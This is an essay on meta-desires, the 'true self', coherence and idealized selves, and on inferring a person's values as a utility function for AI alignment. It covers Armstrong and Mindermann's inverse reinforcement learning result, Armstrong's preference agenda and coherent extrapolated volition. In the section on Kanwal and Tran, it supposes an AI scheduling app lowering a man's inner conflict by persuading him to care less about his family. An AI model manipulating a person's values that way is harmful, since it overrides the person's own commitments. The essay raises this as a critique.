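In their first study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. Their second study replicated this finding and showed that the observers' own moral values influenced their answers. People who disagree about what is good can therefore disagree about which side of someone's inner conflict reflects their true self.

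Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, applies this to philosophers' standard example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In the reversed case, Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to treat the aversion as part of her true self. In a third case, where neither desire is especially good or bad, she is strongly drawn to one university subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another. Knobe reports that most people side with the unreflective desire. He gives no figures for the three cases.

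The effect also appears when a person isn't rejecting one of his own desires. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* described a man whose character changed after he took a drug. People judged him much further from his true self if his character got worse than if it improved, whether the drug was good or bad. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) found in five experiments that people tend to believe everyone has a true self that calls them to be virtuous. This belief also affected whether they thought someone had shown weakness of will. So an observer who calls a lapse "weak" may partly be expressing approval of the resolution that was broken.

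People see their own true selves as even better than other people's. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a replication project with about 800 participants, people on average rated their own true selves 82.8 for goodness and 15.0 for badness, and other people's 71.8 and 27.2. Judgements about the true self correlated only weakly with what participants took the social norms to be, with most correlations between 0.07 and 0.21 in one study and between 0.10 and 0.30 in the other. These correlations give little support to the idea that people simply call whatever society admires the true self.

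The experiments weaken the argument that the addict's wish to stop wanting heroin is more truly his own than his craving because it seems obviously so. It may seem obvious mainly because heroin is harmful. But the experiments can't show that meta-desires lack authority, since people's intuitions about true selves may be wrong, and Frankfurt could say that his account of identification is meant to improve on the ordinary idea of a true self, not to describe it.

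### Does their origin discredit them?

If meta-desires come from wanting approval, someone might argue that they deserve less respect than they get:

1. Meta-desires come mostly from the drive for status or approval.
2. That drive doesn't track what is good for the person.
3. So meta-desires deserve no special weight against the desires they are about.

Nobody has established the first premise, that meta-desires are mostly about approval, and other explanations fit some of the evidence at least as well. Even if the premise is true, it allows exceptions. A smoker who wants to quit because she coughs can accept it and still deny that her own meta-desire is about approval.

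The second premise is right in some cases. Sandra's friends would approve of her using heroin, and Huck's conscience reflected the opinions of a town that kept slaves. A person who trusted approval in either situation would go badly wrong.

Still, approval may carry moral information. Status goes partly to people who seem able to help others, so someone who wants it has a motive to become useful and reliable. A man can also learn from other people's disapproval how his temper affects them. But traits that benefit others can harm the person who has them, as when a family admires a mother because she never rests. The second premise is about the person's *own* good, and the best informants about that are people who care about the person. A sister, for example, may notice what drinking is doing to her brother before he does.

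The argument also has to assume that a desire deserves special weight only if its source tracks what is good for the person. But a woman may have taken up the violin to impress a boy and find, twenty years later, that playing is one of the best things in her life. How she came to want it doesn't settle whether it is worth wanting. The origin of a desire matters more when the desire is her only reason to think its object is worth wanting. If she thinks she should be more ambitious only because she wishes she were, and would have wished the opposite if she had different friends, she has good reason to trust the wish less.

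Watson would accept part of the argument. He held that a desire resting solely on upbringing is no more a value than hunger is, even if the person expresses it in moral language and feels guilty about acting against it. His example is a man who can't bring himself to divorce although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. If the man did see one, he would have a reason for his reluctance, and its origin in his upbringing wouldn't matter.

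Object-level desires don't have a nobler origin than meta-desires. Appetites for sugar, sex and rest presumably evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, which isn't the same as making anyone's life go well. This refutes the view that people should side with their appetites because those, unlike meta-desires, are genuine, but it leaves open the weaker conclusion that meta-desires deserve no special weight.

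The debunking argument also assumes that there is a fact about what is good for a person, apart from what she would want to want. On Lewis's theory, there may be no such fact. In that case, the source of a wish matters only if learning about it would change the wish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman with a passion for some cause, who would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. Byrnes, by contrast, believes that social drives taught him to value integrity, and he still wants to have it. On this approach, the debunking argument undermines the woman's passion but not Byrnes's wish to have integrity.

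### Is incoherence a reason to change?

A meta-desire for coherence does not favour any particular object-level desire. This raises the further problem of whether a bad fit between desires is itself a reason to drop one of them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) that people have no reason to be coherent as such. He was writing about requirements on beliefs and intentions, such as the requirement to intend to do what you believe you have conclusive reason to do. A man might believe, on terrible evidence, that he ought to give his savings to a fortune-teller. If coherence gave him a reason to intend what he believes he ought to do, his belief would help create a reason to hand over the money.

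A natural reply is that coherence forbids only the combination of believing he ought to pay her and not intending to, so he could equally well drop the belief. Kolodny objected that this doesn't fit how people reason. The man can sensibly form the intention to pay her because he believes he ought to, but he can't sensibly conclude that he needn't pay her because he doesn't intend to.

Kolodny also explained why incoherence still feels like a mistake. A person who believes he has a reason feels the pull of that apparent reason, with no additional pull towards being consistent. On this account, a smoker who thinks she should quit is thinking about her lungs and her money, and if she were wrong about both, she would have no reason left to quit.

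Incoherence can still be harmful if Kolodny is right, since the risk of a money pump is a reason to change circular preferences. But that reason comes from the money a person could lose rather than the incoherence itself, and it is only as strong as the chance of meeting someone who would exploit those preferences.

Bratman defended a stronger connection, arguing that a person can govern her own life only if she has a clear position on how to live it. A woman who plans to sell her house this year and also plans to raise her children in it has no clear position on where to live, so neither plan represents her position. Anyone who has reason to govern herself, and is able to, therefore has reason to keep her plans consistent.

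Bratman's theory of planning also partly answers Watson. Some higher-order attitudes are policies, not just extra desires. A man may have a policy of giving his anger no weight when he decides how to treat his children. If he keeps it for years, it shapes what he notices, what he plans and how he thinks about his past. Bratman holds that the policy represents where the man stands because it organises his life over time, which a passing wish does not do.

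Even so, this doesn't support a general duty to be coherent, because it applies to plans more than to desires and depends on self-governance being worth having. A policy can also organise a whole life around a bad idea. For example, Huck would in one sense have governed himself better if he had managed to hand Jim over.

The researcher Katja Grace has doubted whether the usual money-pump argument gives an incoherent agent any reason of her own to reform. In one of her examples, a person is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. This person would be willing to pay two dollars for an apple and then sell it for one, losing a dollar without making any trade she regards as a loss. She would be equally willing to make the trades in reverse and gain a dollar. Repeating these trades could leave her rich or broke, and neither outcome is worse according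 to the exchange rates she accepts.

The inconsistency also affects how she values other goods. If she thinks a loaf of bread is worth two dollars, it is worth one apple at one of her rates and two at the other. Grace suspects that a single inconsistency can leave an agent implicitly indifferent between a great many things, though she isn't sure it always does.

This person loses money through trades that are acceptable by her own valuations. If an adviser told her to reform because of the loss, she could ask why she should trust the valuation by which the result is a loss and ignore the ones by which every step was acceptable. Her valuations give her as much reason to stay as she is, or even to become less coherent, as to become more coherent.

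Grace noticed that real people don't behave as if this were true. Slightly incoherent people don't think they are indifferent between everything, and her impression is that people become more coherent over time. One explanation is that people trust some of their valuations more than others. Someone who found that she had paid a dollar to end up where she started would probably feel sure that she preferred having the dollar, and conclude that one of her prices for apples was wrong. In Neurath's terms, she would be standing on her preference for more money while she replaced the price. This repair is sensible, but it depends on her trust in that preference, because she couldn't have worked out which plank to replace from the incoherence alone.

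### Which ideal self?

Lewis and Smith both appeal to what people would want under better conditions. Carlsmith has been drawn to such views, but his main worry is that there are many ways to improve a person and no obvious way to choose between them.

Giving someone full information, which sounds like the least controversial way to improve them, would require more than a human brain could hold. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something he can't explain to the present Carlsmith. The galaxy-sized version says it would be a terrible mistake to choose a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead. He may have seen something precious, or he may have changed so much that his values are alien to the present Carlsmith.

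More information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. A person who knows everything still has to decide how to weigh a wish to be generous against a wish to be free, and his decision might depend on the order in which he learned things. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before he read it and enlightening afterward.

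A person could instead use her present attitudes to decide which improvements count. She might want to be calmer, kinder and more consistent, and take her ideal self to be whoever she would become with those qualities. This gives meta-desires the authority that Watson questioned, and Carlsmith questions it in much the same way. If a man wants his co-worker to suffer but wishes he didn't, Carlsmith asks why the second desire should be able to eliminate the first, since both are desires. He also asks why consistency should be a fixed requirement that can remove other values, rather than one value among many, though he thinks there is more to be said for consistency than he says there. People also disagree with themselves about who they would like to be, and they can be wrong about it.

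Asking the improved self to approve the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because nearly any procedure that changes people's desires could produce people who approve of it. Someone brainwashed by a cult, for example, will usually approve of what the cult did.

Carlsmith accepts that the different improved selves might agree about many things. Few plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Where they disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers and deciding how much to listen to each. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to become that person, whatever the procedure's result.

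A woman who wishes her desires were more coherent is in a similar position. One improved version of her has settled every conflict between her work, her friends and her sleep, and can rank any two days of her life. Another has thought just as hard and kept some of the conflicts, because she found that each side had some merit. Both may sympathize with her present self and recommend their own way of living. Carlsmith thinks she then has to choose, and that the choice partly makes her who she is. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but he expects that it does, if only because a person who picks at random between two identical haystacks doesn't care which she gets.

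## Can a person's values be modelled as one coherent utility function?

A woman can take her time choosing between improved versions of herself. But anyone who wants to help her in the meantime, such as a doctor, a government or a software designer, needs a working description of what she wants. Economists and many AI researchers use a utility function for this.

Saying that a utility function models a person's values could mean that it describes what she does, what she would choose on reflection, or what other people ought to help her get. Suppose she smokes every evening but would choose on reflection to quit. A function that describes her behaviour ranks smoking highly, while one that describes her reflective choices ranks it low. Her doctor may think he ought to help her quit regardless of what she would choose, or that he ought to give her the facts and leave her alone.

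A person's wish to be more coherent is mainly evidence of what she would choose on reflection. We can infer little from it about how coherently she acts, since people can wish for coherence because they lack it. The wish suggests that, if she could reconsider, she would try to remove the conflicts among her desires, and one function might then fit the desires that remained. It doesn't settle the moral question of whether other people should help her get whatever that function ranks highest.

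Millidge denies that a utility function describes what people do. He argues that people single-mindedly pursue little beyond basic needs such as food and water, often don't know what they want out of life, act against values they profess, and sometimes change those values after a conversation. This is good evidence against a simple, lasting utility function. But some function will always fit, because a function can be made as detailed as necessary. For example, a function that assigns 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else fits anyone's behaviour perfectly, but it is useless to someone who wants to help that person.

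### What behaviour leaves open

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a person's aims from their behaviour. They describe these aims by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that researchers can't identify this function from behaviour unless they assume something about how the person turns aims into actions.

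They call whatever does this turning the planner. It includes the person's good sense as well as any biases and lapses. Let R be the reward function, p the planner, and π the person's policy, meaning a full account of what the person would do in every situation. Then

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

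Suppose a man eats cake whenever someone offers it to him.

| Reading | What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Eating is worth 1, refusing 0 | He does what is worth most to him |
| Perverse cake-hater | Eating is worth −1, refusing 0 | He does what is worth least to him |
| Weak-willed dieter | Eating brings 2 in pleasure now and 3 in harm later, a net loss of 1 | He counts later harm at half, so eating seems worth 0.5 |

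All three men eat the cake every time. If we watch such a man for longer, the possible explanations change, but more than one still fits. If he never keeps cake at home, he looks like a dieter avoiding temptation, but he could also be a rational man who likes cake only in company. The perverse reading also fits if his tastes are the opposite of the rational man's. His words don't settle it either, because talking is behaviour too. If he says he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake, he may want sympathy, or want people to think he watches his weight.

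Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. A man who eats cake could really be aiming to build bridges, but with a planner so poor that he eats cake instead. This holds even if the observer already knows his whole policy and can predict everything he will do.

Some uncertainty about a reward function is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the man's ranking. But the uncertainty about his planner can badly mislead a helper. Suppose having cake is worth either 1 or −1 to him, and going without is worth the opposite. A helper who guesses wrong leaves him 2 worse off than he could have been. A helper who tosses a coin leaves him 1 worse off on average, whichever is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Tom Everitt and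 colleagues: whatever a helper does, there is some reward function by which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, in which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)]).

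Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the dieter gives in nine times out of ten and β is 1. The model then gives eating a utility about 2.2 higher than refusing, because exp(2.2) is about 9. This represents a regular weakness as a strong preference, because the formula allows only for random mistakes and his nearly all go the same way.

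### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, so perhaps the simplest combination of planner and reward function is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring a combination's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any combination that fits the man's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd combinations come close to this minimum:

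- he wants nothing, and his planner is just a list of what he does;
- he wants to do exactly what he does, and always does what he wants most at that moment;
- he wants to avoid exactly what he does, and always does what he wants least at that moment.

Anyone with a program for the man's behaviour can build each of these absurd combinations by adding a few lines. A sensible combination needs more, because it has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate model of someone's mistakes would have to include differences like that. To use invented figures, if the man's behaviour takes 10,000 lines to describe, an absurd combination might take 10,010 and a sensible one 12,000.

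Ruling out the absurd combinations would still leave the sensible one's mirror image. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In one model, a man wants mostly sensible things and sometimes fails to get them. In another, he wants the opposite and fails in the opposite way. The second model's program needs only two more minus signs, so it is about as long as the first, and we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

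The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. They conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible combinations are longer than absurd ones. One of their reasons is that people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even change their minds, as some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects did about the Allais paradox. If these judgments depend on a person's culture and on how someone asks the question, they contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

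A reader called Veedrac objected that real people aren't arbitrary computer programs, and that there is a fact about what they like. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose for some purpose, not a fact about the person. He argued that they feel like a fact because people share an evolved capacity for empathy and so interpret each other in much the same way. In response, Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A scale could assign higher numbers to colder things, but some things would still be hotter than others.

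Veedrac's objection doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about behaviour. But it weakens the step from "behaviour can't reveal preferences" to "there are no preferences to reveal". A man's enjoyment of cake happens in him, and evidence about his brain might show whether he loves or hates it. It would be harder to find evidence in his brain of how much that enjoyment *should* count against his wish to be thin.

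### Letting people say which desires count

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences must add normative assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. A person's meta-preferences are a natural place to look for them. If the man who eats cake wishes he ate less, perhaps it is right to read him as a dieter because he would endorse that reading.

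An early proposal of this kind, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, starts with the preferences that a person's choices seem to reveal, then removes biases, counting something as a bias only if the person does. It lists cases that a model of "true preferences plus noise" can't easily handle, including people who wish to be consistent but fail.

The wish to be consistent also has exceptions. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waitress mentions that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like that. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since removing the largest slice changes which of the others he takes, and few people would call this a mistake. The proposal therefore lets a third-order preference for good manners override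 the second-order preference for consistency. In general, it lets higher levels overrule lower ones, because it isn't clear how to weigh them against each other.

Armstrong set out a research agenda that tried to weigh all of one person's preferences and combine them into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions.

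The agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The AI would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation might create preferences the person didn't have. It would group similar preferences, extend them to unfamiliar situations, put them on a common scale and add them up. The theorem about behaviour doesn't rule this out, because partial preferences are part of people's thoughts rather than their behaviour. Armstrong accepts that treating these thoughts as a person's preferences is a normative assumption.

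Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, but they don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong wants a utility function for practical reasons, mainly because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of preferences in an agent that can change itself. He doesn't think people already have one.

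Suppose the smoker's craving favours smoking with a weight of 3, and her stated preference opposes it with a weight of 1. If the AI adds these up, smoking wins by 2. But she also says she wishes she craved cigarettes less, which the AI could take as a reason to multiply the craving's weight by some factor. With a factor of 0.2, the craving counts for 0.6 and abstaining wins by 0.4. With a factor of 0.5, it counts for 1.5 and smoking wins by 0.5. The result changes at a factor of one third, and she has never said what the factor should be.

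The number is hard to get from her. She might accept either a pill that halved her craving or one that cut it by four fifths, so her acceptance shows only that she wants it reduced. The AI could ask what she would pay for each pill, but she might name a higher price after breakfast than after dinner. She also never said that her wish should multiply her craving by a number. If the wish is a veto, she should abstain, but if it subtracts 1 from the craving, she should smoke.

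Her wish for coherence doesn't help the AI choose a number either, because any number it uses will produce a utility function that ranks all her options without contradiction. One such function ranks smoking above not smoking, and another ranks it below.

Armstrong hopes that these choices of method won't matter much, since any reasonable version should avoid disasters. That seems plausible for extreme cases, because almost any weighting of people's preferences would reject a plan to spare them pain by ending all human contact. But conflicts between desires and meta-desires are usually more like the smoker's, where small differences in method matter. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that working through the example suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

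Some meta-preferences also apply to themselves. A wish to give simple preferences more weight is itself simple, so it could increase its own weight. Armstrong proposes that each meta-preference should affect only preferences below it. He has no full solution for people's dislike of having values imposed on them. If a machine told the smoker what she really preferred, she might reject an answer she would have accepted had she reached it herself. He suggests involving people in building the utility function so that they feel it is theirs.

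Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to the project, objects in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that the procedure has too many parts designed by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers gave up such parts in favour of larger models and more computing power, and he suspects the same may be true here. He also doubts that people can reliably say how their own preferences should be combined, since what they say would often be disastrous in practice. In the discussion that followed, he added that wanting to preserve their self-image can make people say foolish things about far-off situations. If so, asking someone what kind of person she would like to be is a poor way to find the missing number.

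### Becoming the people we wish we were

Even a simple wish to quit smoking can mean several things. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* mentions three. The smoker might take a pill that would stop her from smoking. She might have certain feelings and ways of talking about quitting. Or, if she were training a very capable AI, she might change its code so that smoking didn't count as one of her real preferences. These often go together, but not always. A man who has talked about quitting for ten years might refuse the pill, and giving his wish to quit a single weight in a utility function would hide that conflict.

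Acting on a meta-preference can also change a person's other meta-preferences. Someone who makes herself more agreeable may come to care more about what others think and wish to be more agreeable still. Steiner compares this to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which represents someone still recognisably human, with some changed preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it may run down to the ocean, where people who started out very different all end up the same. He isn't sure the metaphor is right, because people also change in sudden jumps.

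The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky included such wishes in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal he published in 2004. The proposal is roughly that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more the people they wished they were. "Coherent" here refers mainly to agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, so it doesn't imply that anyone satisfies the four axioms.

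Learning more can often improve a person's wishes in an uncontroversial way. If a man wants a diamond and reaches for the wrong box, he wants, in an obvious sense, the box that contains it. But the clause about the people we wish we were gives authority to meta-desires, including bad ones. Huckleberry Finn wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn Jim in. If he learned more about slavery first, he would probably drop that wish, but if he became that boy first, he might lose the sympathy that would have made the knowledge matter to him.

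The order therefore matters, as it does in Carlsmith's examples. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the extrapolation itself should proceed as people wish, but that only moves the problem to a further meta-desire.

### Is there a coherent person underneath?

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a similar assumption in their own field. Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often reason as if each person had an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, and psychological errors kept this agent from getting what it wanted. On this view, removing the errors would reveal what the person really prefers. Infante and colleagues argued that psychology gives no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

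Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. If he wrongly believes that the cake has few calories, someone can correct him. But he may know all the relevant facts, make no error of reasoning, and still feel more like eating whatever he sees first. In that case there is no mistake to correct, and no reason to think that he "really" prefers either the cake or the fruit.

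The experiments in which people revised their choices partly support this criticism. Reflection made some people's choices more coherent but left many conflicts in place, so it doesn't follow that more reflection would eventually give everyone a utility function.

Millidge goes further and says there is no coherent system of values to discover, and that the philosophers' search for one is doomed. He thinks values are concepts that people pick up from their culture, and that nothing in the brain forces those concepts to fit together. He compares the search to looking for a set of grammatical rules that explains every quirk of a language. He still thinks people can teach values to a machine, much as they can teach it a language without using such rules.

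Byrnes thought this was too strong. He would say only that there is no particular reason to expect the search to succeed, and that the philosophers might get very lucky. Millidge accepted that success is logically possible but gives it very low odds. Byrnes's version is easier to defend, because people's values could fit together even though nothing guarantees that they will.

A reader of their exchange observed that the chances of modelling a person's values as one coherent system depend on what the system is for. A system with only a few concepts is unlikely to describe everything a person does. A system meant to guide her can leave out some of what she does now, and it is easier to build if it leaves out more and allows more values. But often several such systems will be possible, with none clearly better for her than the others.

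This also explains how Millidge can say both that people want to be more coherent and that there is no coherent system of values to find. Someone can want their values to conflict less without there being one correct way to resolve each conflict. His scepticism doesn't refute Armstrong, who wants to build a utility function rather than discover one. But that function would depend on the choices of whoever builds it, as the smoker's case shows.

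### Doing without a single function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether helpers need a single function. They criticise a group of assumptions they call preferentist, including that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must do so, and that an AI should serve a person by satisfying her preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and can't always compare those values on one scale. Learning a reward function may work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one thing for another, such as price against travel time when booking a train. For anything broader, they think an AI should aim to be a good assistant by standards the people affected have agreed on.

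One alternative is to represent each preference by a range of numbers. Suppose we know only that the smoker's craving should be multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 0.5. Nicotine gum would satisfy two thirds of the craving, and she has no objection to it.

| | Craving multiplied by 0.2 | Craving multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Chew gum | 0.4 | 1.0 |

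The gum is the best option across the whole range, so a helper can recommend it without knowing the exact number. If there is no gum, the helper can't rank smoking against abstaining and can only leave the choice to her. Her modelled preferences are then incomplete, which violates the completeness axiom. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments count against incomplete preferences, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a rational agent need not satisfy expected utility theory. With an incomplete ranking, the helper at least avoids inventing a preference she never expressed.

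Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the idea of coherence but use it as a limit on what an AI may do to a person. They divide people's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, as when a man takes on more work to support his family and then has no time for them.

Kanwal and Tran call keeping these layers in harmony "inner coherence", and treat it as a meta-preference. Let D_t be the amount of disagreement between the layers at time t, and let γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, reduce the weight of later disagreement. An AI may follow a course of action only if

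Σ γ^t·D_t ≤ ε,

where ε is the most disagreement it may cause in total. To take an invented case, suppose ε is 1 and γ is 1. A scheduling app that leaves the man's disagreement at 0.2 in each of three months adds up to 0.6 and is allowed. One that keeps finding him extra shifts, so that his disagreement rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8, adds up to 1.5 and isn't.

This is a more modest use of coherence, because the layers don't have to merge into one function. But someone has to set ε, a number the man never gave. The app could also reduce his inner disagreement by persuading him to care less about his family. Kanwal and Tran want further limits, including protection against manipulation and a requirement that people endorse the changes on reflection, and much of the protection against such outcomes would have to come from these limits. Huck's case also shows a risk in reducing inner conflict,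 because his own conflict saved Jim.

The "meta-preference" for limiting inner conflict is also a rule that designers impose on an AI, and a particular person may not want it. Some people score low on preference for consistency, and a few want to follow their whims, so these people may not mind the conflict that the rule would protect them from.

### What each explanation would put into the function

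If someone does build a utility function with the help of a person's meta-desires, its contents will depend on where those meta-desires come from.

Under the status account, the function would largely reflect what the person's audience admires. Suppose the smoker disapproves of smoking and wishes she craved cigarettes less, both because she pictures her husband's disappointment. A procedure that gives her disapproval a weight of 1 and also uses her wish to shrink the craving counts his opinion twice. If she later spends most of her time with colleagues who smoke, the same procedure might give the craving its full weight. The function isn't necessarily wrong, since her husband may be right about her lungs, but a helper who relied on it would partly be serving him.

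If meta-desires come from the way people discount delayed rewards, the utility function would encode how people value options that are still far off. The writer who must choose between drinking on day 10 and finishing a story on day 13 prefers the story on most days and the drink on the last day. Armstrong's function describes a person at about one moment, so it would change as the person does. Armstrong considers averaging over a period, but warns that a short period gives too much weight to passing urges and a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. The writer's result depends on the length of the period. Adding up the daily values of each option over days 6 to 10 favours the drink, by 91.3 to 88.5. Starting one day earlier favours the story, by 99.6 to 98.0.

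If people's meta-desires look simple because they leave out details, whoever builds a utility function from them would have to fill those details in. Steiner gives the example of wanting to be healthy. Today, someone who values health in general and someone who values keeping their organs in a certain condition would make much the same choices. If technology allowed people to replace their organs with machines, the first might agree and the second refuse. Both could describe their desire as "I want to be healthy", so the person building the function has to guess which they mean or ask them.

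The planning account gives the person a larger role, because the function would be a policy she could adopt, like the father's policy about his anger in Bratman's theory. The smoker could adopt a policy of treating her craving as a fifth as important as it feels. She would then have chosen the figure of 0.2, so nobody would need to infer it from her behaviour. She could try the policy for a month and change it if it made her miserable. But the function would cover only the parts of her life that she had planned and leave the rest unranked.
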